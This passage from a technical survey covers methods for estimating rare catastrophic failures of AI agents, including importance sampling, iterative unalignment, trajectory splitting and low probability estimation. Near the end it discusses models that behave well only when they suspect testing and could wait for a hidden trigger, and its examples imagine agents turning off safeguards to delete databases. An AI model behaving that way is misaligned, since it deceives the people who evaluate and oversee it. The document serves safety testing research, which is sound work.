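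There is little published evidence on this question. Williams and colleagues tested whether their simulation could predict if a type of misbehavior would become more or less common with the next model. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real user prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. For disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

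This result suggests that g varies from model to model, so testers who measure it on one model shouldn't assume it for the next. That assumption is especially doubtful for prompts that earlier models failed on, because developers may have trained the new model to handle them. The result doesn't refute g ≥ 1, since a set of prompts could be far more dangerous than real use for every model and still be useless for tracking changes. Challenging Prompts covered only disallowed content, so they provided no evidence about calculator hacking. Given how hard g is to establish, using half the episodes for random draws from the target population seems well worthwhile, because the resulting bound of 6/n doesn't depend on g.

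### What researchers have tried so far

Because freely chosen tests can't measure average performance, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, test whether the system has a weak area, meaning a group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total and on which accuracy falls below a threshold. An auditor bets that a chosen group is weak, draws a case from it, and wins or loses depending on the system's answer. The most successful version of the method keeps updating its estimate of how weak the group is and divides the betting money among many possible starting times, since the auditor may take a while to find the weak area.

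One experiment simulated a model with a weakness in chemistry on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Adaptive auditors detected the weakness more often than auditors with a fixed plan, and an auditor who knew where to look could detect it with 15 to 25 answers. Another experiment audited a system that extracts facts, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. Without being told the categories, the auditor learned to concentrate on those with low agreement.

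Bets of this kind can expose a rare failure quickly. Suppose a developer says its agent fails at most once in 100,000 episodes, and an auditor bets on a rate of one in 1,000. Each failure multiplies the auditor's wealth by 100, and each clean episode reduces it by about 0.1%. One failure in the first 1,600 episodes is enough to reject the developer's figure.

It is much harder to show that a system is sound than to show that it has a weak area. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues have the auditor set a budget, the number of cases within which it expects to find any weak area. They prove that before this budget runs out, no valid procedure can pass a sound system more often than the procedure's permitted error rate. In their experiments, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weak area. Those passes correctly reported that the audit had found nothing, but a reader could easily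 take them to mean that the system was sound.

*CELEUS* addresses the more familiar problem of estimating an average with fewer labels. It uses a smaller model to predict the unlabeled answers, then corrects those predictions with weighted results from the labeled ones. To reach an interval five percentage points wide on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it needed 3,242 labels, compared with 8,144 for a standard betting method. Across three benchmarks, it used 54% to 62% fewer labels. In a simulated test, an earlier method that adapts its groupings to the data missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

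The method in *CELEUS* would need changes before it could bound rare events. It treats the benchmark as a sample from a wider population and widens its interval to allow for this. Even with the largest set, 127,600 questions, this adds 0.4 percentage points to each side of the interval, however many answers people label. Reducing that addition to one in 100,000 with the same formula would take about 22 billion questions, though a formula designed for rare events would need far fewer.

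*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to decide how much to bet on each test of a real robot. A bad simulator makes the interval wider but never invalid, because the guarantee holds for any bet placed before the result is known. The guarantee assumes that the real tests are independent draws from one fixed distribution. After n tests without a failure, the possible gain from a simulator is small, because even a perfect one can't bring the bound below about 3/n, and betting everything on every test already achieves that.

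Li and colleagues applied their betting method to real coding sessions, where the chance of meeting a new kind of failure fell from about 15% to below 10% as testing went on. In 97.3% of 1,000 repetitions, each with 3,000 sessions, their bound stayed above the true chance throughout. They also tried an automated judge with occasional careful checks. To show that the chance was below 10%, this version needed 896 carefully labeled sessions instead of 3,045, but it had to run 8,943 sessions in total. It is therefore useful when careful labels are hard to get, but not when each session takes an agent many hours.

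None of these methods has been tried on truly rare events:

| Work | Data | Scale of the quantity studied |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Vossler and colleagues | Science questions, clinical notes | Weak areas covering at least 5% of inputs |
| *CELEUS* | Three text benchmarks | Error rates, to an interval 5 points wide |
| Hsu and Shekhar | Synthetic sets of 500 questions | Accuracy, to an interval 5 to 15 points wide |
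| Chen and Weng | Synthetic examples | Average performance scores |
| Li and colleagues | Coding sessions, synthetic data | New failures at rates of about 5% to 15% |

Williams and colleagues came closest to the rates that matter for catastrophes. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations and set out to detect new kinds of misbehavior at rates as low as 3 in 100,000. But they studied misbehavior in chat responses, most of it far from catastrophic, and they didn't use a confidence sequence.

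## Importance sampling from a model that fails more often

Testers who favor some tasks over others can correct for it by weighting each failure by P(x)/Q(x). Importance sampling applies the same correction to an agent's actions on a single task. Testers run an altered copy of the model, called the proposal, that fails far more often. They then multiply each failure by the original model's probability of producing it, divided by the proposal's. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) recounts how Wu and Hilton applied the idea to a model's inputs instead of its outputs. A few hundred samples can give a rough estimate of a rate below one in a million if the proposal is good. A bad proposal usually makes the estimate too low, and the standard error may not show the problem.

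### The estimator

Fix one task, and let P(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y. Let h(y) be 1 if that output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability for the task is

p = Σ P(y) h(y), summed over all possible outputs.

If the proposal produces y with probability Q(y), multiplying and dividing by Q(y) gives

p = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y).

This is an average over outputs of the proposal. Testers can therefore draw n outputs from the proposal, give each one the weight w(y) = P(y)/Q(y), and calculate

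p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ).

Researchers can compute the weights because a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) before choosing one. The calculation requires these probabilities from both models, so outside testers usually can't do it for a commercial model.

The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every catastrophic output that the original model can. This shared-support condition requires Q(y) to be above zero wherever P(y)h(y) is. Ordinary sampling settings can break it. For example, many systems discard the least likely tokens at each step, and a proposal that does this cannot produce some of the original model's outputs.

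Suppose a payment agent sends money to the wrong account once in 100,000 runs. An altered copy does so in one run out of four, because the alteration multiplied the probability of every such output by 25,000. Each failure has a weight of 1/25,000. In 1,000 runs of the copy, testers see about 250 failures, and the estimate is 250/(25,000 × 1,000), or 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Counting failures in the original agent would take about 33 million runs to be as precise.

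Real alterations don't raise all failures equally. Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate, relative to p², into two parts:

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are failures, and χ² measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original model's. Suppose the payment agent can fail in two equally likely ways, and the altered copy produces the first in 24.9% of runs and the second in 0.1%. The copy still fails in a quarter of runs, but the standard error rises from 5% to 50%. In 37% of campaigns of 1,000 runs, the second kind of failure never appears, and the estimate in those campaigns is about half the true rate.

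### The ideal proposal

Both parts of the variance vanish for the proposal

Q*(y) = P(y) h(y) / p.

The ideal model to sample from, Q*, produces only catastrophic outputs, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every weight equals p, so one sample gives the exact answer. But the formula for Q* contains p, the number that testers want to find. They could sample from Q* by running the original model and keeping only its failures, but that takes 1/p runs per sample on average. To generate such outputs token by token, they would need to know the chance of an eventual catastrophe after every partial output. Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token, this chance is p itself.

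Testers therefore look for a proposal close to the ideal. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the average of ln[Q*(y)/Q(y)] over outputs drawn from Q*. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in a fairly general setting, an accurate estimate takes about e^D samples. If testers use the original model as its own proposal, D is ln(1/p), and e^D is 1/p, the average number of samples needed to see one failure. For a failure rate of one in a million, D is 13.8. A proposal that halves D to 6.9 cuts the requirement from about a million samples to about a thousand.

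*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to converge on the true rate p as the event grows rarer. If the proposal produces a failure y that is typical of the original model, that failure adds w(y)/n to the estimate, and this amount must become negligible compared with p. The condition is hard to check in practice because testers may never have seen the original model's typical failures.

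### An altered copy as the proposal

Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) used importance sampling because one answer per request misses many failures. They had found this by repeatedly sampling answers to 313 harmful requests. Small samples could also rank models in the wrong order. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers per request it had given harmful answers to more.

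Their proposal is an altered copy of the model under test, with an adjustable strength of alteration. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the original model's harmful answers less. Angell and colleagues use two devices to keep the copy close to the original:

- **Mixing.** The probability of each token is a blend, with a share α from the original model and the rest from the altered copy. Every token the original model could produce then remains possible, so the shared-support condition holds. No token's ratio can exceed 1/α, but these ratios multiply. At α = ½, the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle reach 10³⁰.
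- **Switching.** The altered copy writes the opening of the answer and the original model writes the rest. Every token after the switch has a ratio of exactly 1 and adds nothing to the spread of the weights.

This leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the alteration, the share α and the switching point. Angell and colleagues choose them by the cross-entropy method, which *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) describes as picking the member of a family of proposals with the smallest divergence from the ideal. Only one part of D depends on the settings φ. Minimizing D therefore amounts to maximizing

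Σ P(y) h(y) ln Q_φ(y),

where the unknown p no longer appears. This sum is itself an average over rare outputs, so Angell and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling too. They draw answers from copies with randomly chosen settings, weight the harmful ones, and calculate how probable each candidate setting would have made them. One batch of answers is enough to compare all the settings. They did this on a tenth of the requests and used the best setting for all 313.

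The cross-entropy method works less well when it has many settings to tune. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) explains that a few samples then carry nearly all the weight, and the search narrows around them. Tuning only three numbers largely avoids this but makes the proposal less flexible.

The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also helped measure how often two models flattered users or made up facts, and the reduction in samples was largest where the behavior was rarest. Angell and colleagues then used extreme value theory to forecast the worst rates among unseen requests.

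The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 tries on average, the 10,000 brute-force answers used for comparison will contain none 37% of the time, and the comparison leaves out such requests. Some of the published estimates are also far too small to check this way, including one of 5 in a trillion for a request to a third model, Phi-4. That estimate may be right, or it may be too low because the altered copy produced only harmful answers that the original model would almost never give and missed more likely ones.

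The method did less well in an outside test by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026). *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* compared it with the paper's own method on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples and five repetitions. In three categories of harmful request, with true rates of about 3.8%, 2.6% and 0.25%, the average importance-sampling estimates were off by 44%, 31% and 129%. Counting failures in the same number of samples from the original model would probably have been more accurate. The proposals in this test gave harmful answers at most 1.6 times as often as the original model, and in one category only half as often, so they had the drawback of uneven weights with little or no increase in failures. The test shows that the saving in samples depends on finding a good proposal for the requests being tested, but it doesn't refute the results of Angell and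 colleagues.

### Iterative unalignment

Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behavior to build and tune the altered copy, and for a catastrophe that has never happened there may be none. Yang and colleagues avoid this with iterative unalignment, which trains the proposal in small steps. The sequence begins with an exact copy of the original model. At each of 300 steps, the current copy writes 128 outputs, and the training program adjusts the copy's parameters to raise

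S − λR.

S is a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, R is a penalty for departing from the original model, and λ sets the balance between them. When the importance weights become too uneven, the program increases λ. The last model in the sequence is the proposal, and fresh samples from it give the estimate.

The score doesn't have to match the catastrophe exactly. If the catastrophe is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest that a score for issuing the delete command might be enough. This score also favors harmless attempts to delete data without the permissions, which wastes samples. A score that is too narrow is worse, because the trained model may hardly ever produce the failures that the score misses.

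To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probabilities they could measure another way. Most were events like "this token appears in the next 10 to 50 tokens". In an ordinary run, one can add up the model's probability of choosing that token next at each position until it first appears. Averaged over many runs, this sum gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even if the token never appears in any of them. About a million ordinary runs were enough to measure probabilities near one in a billion with a standard error of about 1%. This method isn't available for an event like wiping a database.

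The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, two small language models, and the rarest event had a probability of 1.1 in a billion. For events on GPT-2 between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 samples gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.17 orders of magnitude. In other words, about 95% of estimates were within a factor of 15 of the truth. The next table shows how many samples on GPT-2 brought 95% of estimates within a factor of ten:

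| Event | Plain sampling | Iterative unalignment | Saving in samples | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 10, probability 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 250,000-fold | 1,750-fold |
| One token in 50, probability 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000-fold | 949-fold |
| Three tokens in a set order, 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |
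| Three tokens in any order, 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196-fold | 11-fold |
| Three tokens in a set order, 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12-fold | none (59 times the cost) |

Training takes too much compute to be worthwhile for common events. The gains were smaller when an event could happen in more ways, such as three tokens appearing in any order, and generally smaller on Gemma-2. Both patterns suggest the method would help less with agents, which are larger models that can cause the same disaster in many ways.

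The baselines did worse. Versions of the method that could adjust only a few parts of the model gained less than the full method. A form of the cross-entropy method that adjusts the same parts gave no measurable saving over plain sampling on 50-token texts. A method that repeatedly rewrites the ends of existing texts found no examples of the three tested events with probabilities below 1 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues left the method of Angell and colleagues out of the comparison because it needs examples of the event.

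They also found that mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy, can hide underestimates. For one token with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰, their estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet this event showed the largest improvement over plain sampling by that measure. An underestimate can be off by at most 100% of the true value, while an overestimate can be off by any amount. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude, so that a tenfold underestimate counts as much as a tenfold overestimate.

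### Why long trajectories are harder

The weight of a trajectory with T steps is the product of T ratios, one for each step:

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T.

Each ratio is the probability of that step under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal, given everything that came before. The average weight is always 1 under the proposal, but the average of w², known as the second moment, grows with length. The effective sample size is roughly n divided by the second moment. If each step multiplies the second moment by 1.01, it grows as follows:

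| Steps | Second moment | Effective sample size of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 500 | 145 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | less than 1 |
| 2,000 | 4 × 10⁸ | less than 1 |

Growth of 1% per step is already slow. If an agent writes 200 tokens per step, that is only about 0.005% per token.

Suppose the two models differ over 2,000 steps only in wording that has nothing to do with the harm. The logarithm of their combined ratio then roughly follows a bell curve, and half of the true failure rate comes from a class of trajectories that the proposal produces only about once in 245,000 runs. A campaign of 10,000 runs has a 96% chance of including none of these trajectories. If it includes none, its estimate will average half the true rate and will usually be even lower.

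The best remedy is to alter as few steps as possible. If the proposal differs from the original model in only 50 of the 2,000 steps, the second moment is 1.6. Testers can do this by switching back to the original model for the other steps, but they must know roughly where failures begin. For example, if an agent might delete the wrong files soon after it runs out of disk space, testers could alter only the steps just after it runs out. Failures that begin elsewhere would stay as rare as before.

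Only text that the model writes adds factors to the weight, so a long prompt is not a problem, but hidden reasoning adds factors. Angell and colleagues describe an extension to reasoning models in which the weight covers both the reasoning and the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. They tested only single answers without hidden reasoning. Yang and colleagues found large gains at every length they tried, but their longest texts had 50 tokens.

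### When tool responses cancel

An agent's trajectory also contains responses from tools and users, and these have probabilities of their own. Let aₜ be the agent's action at step t and oₜ the response it receives. The probability of the trajectory under the original model is then a product of terms

P(aₜ | history) × E(oₜ | history, aₜ),

where E describes the environment. Under the proposal, Q replaces P. If E is the same in both cases, it cancels from the ratio, and testers never need to know the probability that a website returns a certain page. Angell and colleagues rely on this in a proposed extension to conversations, where a simulated user takes the place of the environment.

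Importance sampling requires that the same history and action lead to the same distribution of responses under both models. The altered agent may still receive very different responses because it acts differently, and this causes no bias. The requirement can fail if the altered agent deletes files and leaves a damaged server for the next run, if a website blocks it after repeated attacks, or if a monitor cuts it off.

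Safety precautions create the same problem. An agent built to cause disasters is too dangerous to run on real systems, so testers have to run it in a sandbox. If the sandbox rejects half of the destructive commands that the real server would accept, the estimate will be half the true rate, and testers won't be able to detect the error from the weights. To correct it, they would need to know the probability of each response in both environments, which they rarely do for real services.

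### What the diagnostics can miss

Suppose an agent can destroy a database in two ways. It executes a faulty cleanup script once in a million runs and restores the wrong backup nine times in a million, so the total rate is 1 in 100,000. Testers know only about the cleanup script. The proposal model they sample from executes the script in half of its runs, but restores the wrong backup only once in a billion.

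In 1,000 runs, they see about 500 failures, each with a weight of 2 in a million. Their estimate is one in a million, which is a tenth of the true value, but it looks very precise because its standard error is only 3%. The estimator is still technically unbiased, because about one campaign in a million will include a wrong backup, which has a weight of 9,000, and the estimated probability from that campaign will be 9.

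Testers have several ways to check an estimate. They can calculate the effective sample size from the observed weights of the failures, (Σw)²/Σw², or look at how much of the estimate comes from the largest weight. They can check that the weights of all runs, harmful or not, average about 1. They can build several proposals and compare the results, or compare the estimate with a plain count. In this example, every check is likely to pass:

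| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Effective sample size of the failures | 500 out of 500 |
| Largest weight | 0.2% of the estimate |
| Average weight of all runs | Indistinguishable from 1 |
| Another proposal based on the cleanup script | Same estimate |
| 10,000 runs of the original model | No failures, with 90% probability |

These checks are still worth running because they catch other problems. A small effective sample size or one dominant weight shows that the estimate depends on a few samples. If two proposals disagree by far more than their standard errors, at least one is probably missing some failures, most likely the one with the lower estimate. Comparing proposals is much more informative when they are based on different ideas of how the agent might fail than when they are variations on one idea. Comparison with brute force shows whether the method works for failures common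 enough to count, but a proposal that covers those may still miss rarer ones.

Large weights can also help testers find a judge's mistakes. Harmless outputs typically have weights near 1, whereas the payment agent's real failures had weights of 1/25,000. In a sample of 1,000 runs, a single false alarm with a weight of 1 would add 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, a hundred times the true rate. Testers should therefore read the flagged outputs with the largest weights themselves.

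To show how a proposal can miss failures, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of an event after sampling. In stories written by a small model, this raised the true probability of toxic text from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the samples from Angell and colleagues' method, the error grew from 3% to 58%, and the estimate was too low. The proposal worked well for the original event but rarely produced the outputs that the new definition added.

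No check based on the observed outputs can rule this out. Yang and colleagues note that the effective sample size can stay high while unseen failures make the true variance arbitrarily large. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) offers a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it too uses only the weights of observed outputs.

A strict upper bound would require proof that no catastrophic output has a weight above some number B. The failure rate would then be at most B times the proposal's failure rate, which testers can bound with the binomial method. For the payment agent, B is 1/25,000, but only on the unproven assumption that the alteration made every failure more likely by the same factor. If 250 of 1,000 runs of the altered copy fail, its failure rate is at most about 27%, and under that assumption the original model's is at most 1.1 in 100,000. Testers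 can't use the largest weight in a sample as B, because an output that never appeared could have a larger one.

Using the original model for a random half of the runs would cap the weights at 2, just as drawing half the tasks from the target population does. But the bound would again be no tighter than the original model's runs alone would allow. Unless testers know more about where failures can occur, 10,000 runs of the original model without a failure still give a bound of 3 in 10,000, even if importance sampling gives an estimate of one in a billion.

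A strict lower bound is much easier to get. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it can exceed 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of campaigns. If the weights and the judge's verdicts are correct, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 1 in 200,000, however poor the proposal is. Importance sampling can give firm evidence that an agent is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe enough.

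## Splitting trajectories and reading model internals

Unlike importance sampling, which makes failures more common by changing the model, splitting only changes which of the model's runs testers continue. They define stages on the way to the catastrophe, save each trajectory that reaches the first stage, run many copies of it from that point, and repeat this at every later stage. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

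### Multiplying the stages

Call the stages A₁, A₂, …, A_K, where A_K is the catastrophe. If no run can reach a stage without passing through all the earlier ones, then

p = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A_K | A_{K−1}).

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of steps in the same way, but they set up the starting point for each step themselves. In splitting, the starting points come from the agent's own runs, so they include any mistakes and half-finished work.

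Suppose an agent can wipe a production database only by finding a password, logging in, listing the databases, judging one to be unused, turning off a deletion safeguard and deleting it. If a tenth of the trajectories that reach each stage complete it, the overall rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Testers start 1,000 runs, and about 100 find the password. They draw saved states at random from those 100 to start 1,000 new runs, and continue this way through all six stages.

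The relative variance of each stage's estimate is (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. If the stages are independent, the six variances add up to about 0.054, so the relative error is √0.054, or about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to be as precise, compared with 6,000 here.

This is the ideal case, in which every trajectory that reaches a stage has the same chance of reaching the next. If only one in 100 of the trajectories that find the password could ever lead to a deletion, there would be a 37% chance that the 100 saved states included none of them. The estimate would then be zero, however many copies the testers ran.

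If none of 1,000 runs from the third stage reaches the fourth, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. The rule of three suggests an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 for that step, or about 3 in a million overall. This assumes the runs are independent, but they started from only about 100 saved states. Treating each state as a cluster, like the shared environments discussed earlier, raises the overall bound to about 3 in 100,000. Even that may be too low, because the states may descend from a few early runs.

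### Why it suits long episodes, and what it needs

The weights in importance sampling become more uneven with every step that the proposal alters. Splitting doesn't need these weights, because the original model takes every step. Testers can therefore use it on commercial models without token probabilities, and they don't have to build an agent that tries to cause disasters. Long episodes also allow more stages, and a copy that starts at step 1,500 of 2,000 doesn't have to rerun the first 1,500.

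To split a trajectory, testers must be able to save an episode and resume it. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes storing a checkpoint at each level with all the simulator state needed to restart. A chatbot's checkpoint needs only the text so far, but an agent's must also include files, databases, running programs, the clock and the agent's memory. Testers can restore mock services of the kind used in *ClawsBench*, but they can't return a live website or a human colleague to an earlier state.

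An incomplete checkpoint can distort the estimate. If login sessions expire while the saved states are in storage, copies that should have continued will stall, and the estimate will be too low. Each copy also needs fresh randomness, or all the copies of one state will do the same thing.

### When stages don't help

Splitting gains little if the agent goes from ordinary behavior to catastrophe in one step. Suppose half of the trajectories that reach each of the first five stages pass it, but only one in 31,250 of those that pass all five goes on to delete the database. The overall rate is still one in a million, but in 97% of campaigns, none of the last 1,000 runs would delete the database.

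A catastrophe can also bypass the stages. Suppose that in one run in 100,000, the agent's first command wipes the database through a shared folder, without a password. The true rate is then 11 in a million. In 99% of campaigns, the 1,000 initial runs would include no such run, and the testers would report a rate of about one in a million with an apparent error of 23%.

Testers can score each trajectory for its progress toward the catastrophe instead of naming stages in advance. In adaptive multilevel splitting, they keep, for example, the highest-scoring tenth of trajectories and use the lowest score in that group as the next level. For this to work, the score still has to rise before the catastrophe happens.

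### Weighted Ensemble sampling

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues adapted Weighted Ensemble sampling, a related method from molecular simulation, to language models. The method generates N texts in parallel, each with weight 1/N. At set checkpoints it sorts the unfinished texts into groups, gives each group about the same number of copies and divides the group's total weight among them.

Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished texts look ordinary and two look suspicious. After copying, there are 50 of each, with a weight of 0.0196 for each ordinary text and 0.0004 for each suspicious one. If ten of the suspicious texts end in failure, the estimate is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%. Because ordinary texts stay in the sample, the estimate is right on average no matter how the method groups the texts. Poor grouping makes it less precise, because one failure among the ordinary texts would add 0.0196, about five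 times the 0.4% estimate.

Ideally, each group would contain texts with the same chance of eventually failing, but nobody knows that chance. A toxicity score works poorly early on, when a story that will turn toxic still reads like any other. Liu and colleagues therefore start by grouping texts with similar activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and switch to the toxicity score at a later checkpoint.

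They tested this on stories from a model with 33 million parameters. For one story opening, about 1.24 in 100,000 continuations were toxic. They ran each method 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run. In the table, the spread for plain sampling and the last column for the two rival methods are calculated from the published figures using Liu and colleagues' formula.

| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Spread between runs, per 100,000 | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
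|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer unfinished texts toward the event | 1.37 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

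Activations clearly made better groups than the score alone, but the best version only doubled the efficiency of plain sampling, and its estimates still varied between runs by more than the true rate. Liu and colleagues emphasize the error of the average over 40 runs, which was 4% for this version and 35% for importance sampling. These errors don't show which method is more accurate, because even the best version's 40-run average has a standard error of about 25%, and the reference rate comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million.

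In the comparison on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Weighted Ensemble's average estimates were off by 16%, 14% and 26% in the three categories, which was closer than importance sampling came. But judging by the spread between the five repetitions, Weighted Ensemble was more precise than plain sampling only in the rarest of the three categories.

The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes after sampling. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxic text, estimates from the versions that used activations stayed within about 2% of the true rate, while importance sampling greatly underestimated it. Because all the text comes from the original model, testers can reuse their samples if they later realize they left out a kind of harm.

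### Subset simulation on black-box models

Splitting can also search over prompts. There is no unfinished run to copy in this case, so subset simulation instead makes small random changes to the prompts that drew the most extreme responses. It keeps a change only if the new response still passes the current threshold. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation to estimate how often models write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat themselves almost endlessly.

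Small changes are hard to define for text, so the method works with lists of 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turns each list into a 40-token prompt, using the numerical representations of tokens in a second model, the surrogate. The model under test only has to receive a prompt and return a response.

Each full run starts with 1,000 random prompts. The 100 most extreme serve as seeds for 900 new ones, and the process repeats until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set of responses reached the target of 20,000. The estimate, which took 3,700 evaluations, is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such response.

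The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. Among ten open-weight models with the same surrogate, estimates for overlong responses ranged from 0.13% to 100%. In 16 of 40 tests on these models, the behavior was common enough to estimate from the first 200 prompts without splitting.

Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with plain sampling in four settings, with five runs each. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in that comparison, and warn that tied scores, which can occur when responses have equal length, can bias the estimate.

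The estimates also depend heavily on the surrogate. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B wrote overlong responses to 54.5% of prompts built from its own token representations, but to only 0.93% of prompts built from the representations of a small Qwen model. Both figures may be correct, since they describe different sets of prompts. Neither set resembles what users write, and Eshra and colleagues say the figures are not estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment. Response length also suits the method unusually well because it can increase gradually, unlike an all-or-nothing action such as deleting a database.

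### Estimating failures too rare to find

Splitting and importance sampling both have to produce at least one failure to give an estimate above zero. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of failures that nobody can find, a problem it calls low probability estimation. Its clearest example is a model that converts its input into a scrambled 256-bit code, called a SHA-256 hash. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of that code's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

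Researchers hope to find similar shortcuts in a network's internals. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center, describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million samples, while waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

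The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If the second and third each held half the time when the first did, the true probability would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 250 billion times the estimate. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs. The Center hopes to detect such dependence by analyzing how the network computes each condition, which is harder than reading the activations.

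The Alignment Research Center is especially interested in models that behave well only because they suspect they are being tested. Such a model would sometimes mistake a test for real use, but perhaps too rarely for testers to catch. In its 2024 note, the Center argues that even an inaccurate estimate could expose such a model, because a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe should do so far more often than one that could only cause it by accident. This works only if the inputs considered include some that would trigger the catastrophic behavior. The Center acknowledges that a model might wait for a signal that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

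The note also describes a flaw in the simple approach of modeling activations one layer at a time. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks that the answers match. They always do, but a layer-by-layer model that treats the two answers as independent coin flips would estimate that they match only half the time.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

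*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the problem in an experiment with known answers. The models are transformers, the standard type of language model, with one, two or four layers. The task is to estimate how often a particular token is the model's top choice for the next token, given random input text. The model always picks its top choice, so all the randomness comes from the input.

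The experiments used eight kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits and jumbled English words, and 256 target tokens for each. The true probabilities, measured by running about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only as much compute as running about 65,000 inputs, so plain sampling would almost always have missed the target token.

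Two of the methods used importance sampling on inputs:

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling** makes input tokens more likely if they tend to raise the target's score. It treats each position in the text separately.
- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling** changes one token at a time in a random walk that favors texts with a high target score, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.

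The other two extrapolated from the activations or scores that ordinary inputs produce:

- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition** splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs. From 10,000 real activations it gets 100 million artificial ones, and it counts how many would produce the target.
- **Gaussian Logit Difference** fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then reads off the chance that the gap closes.

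Both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the one that uses a random walk worked better on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to more complex interactions between tokens in larger models.

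### Splitting in activation space

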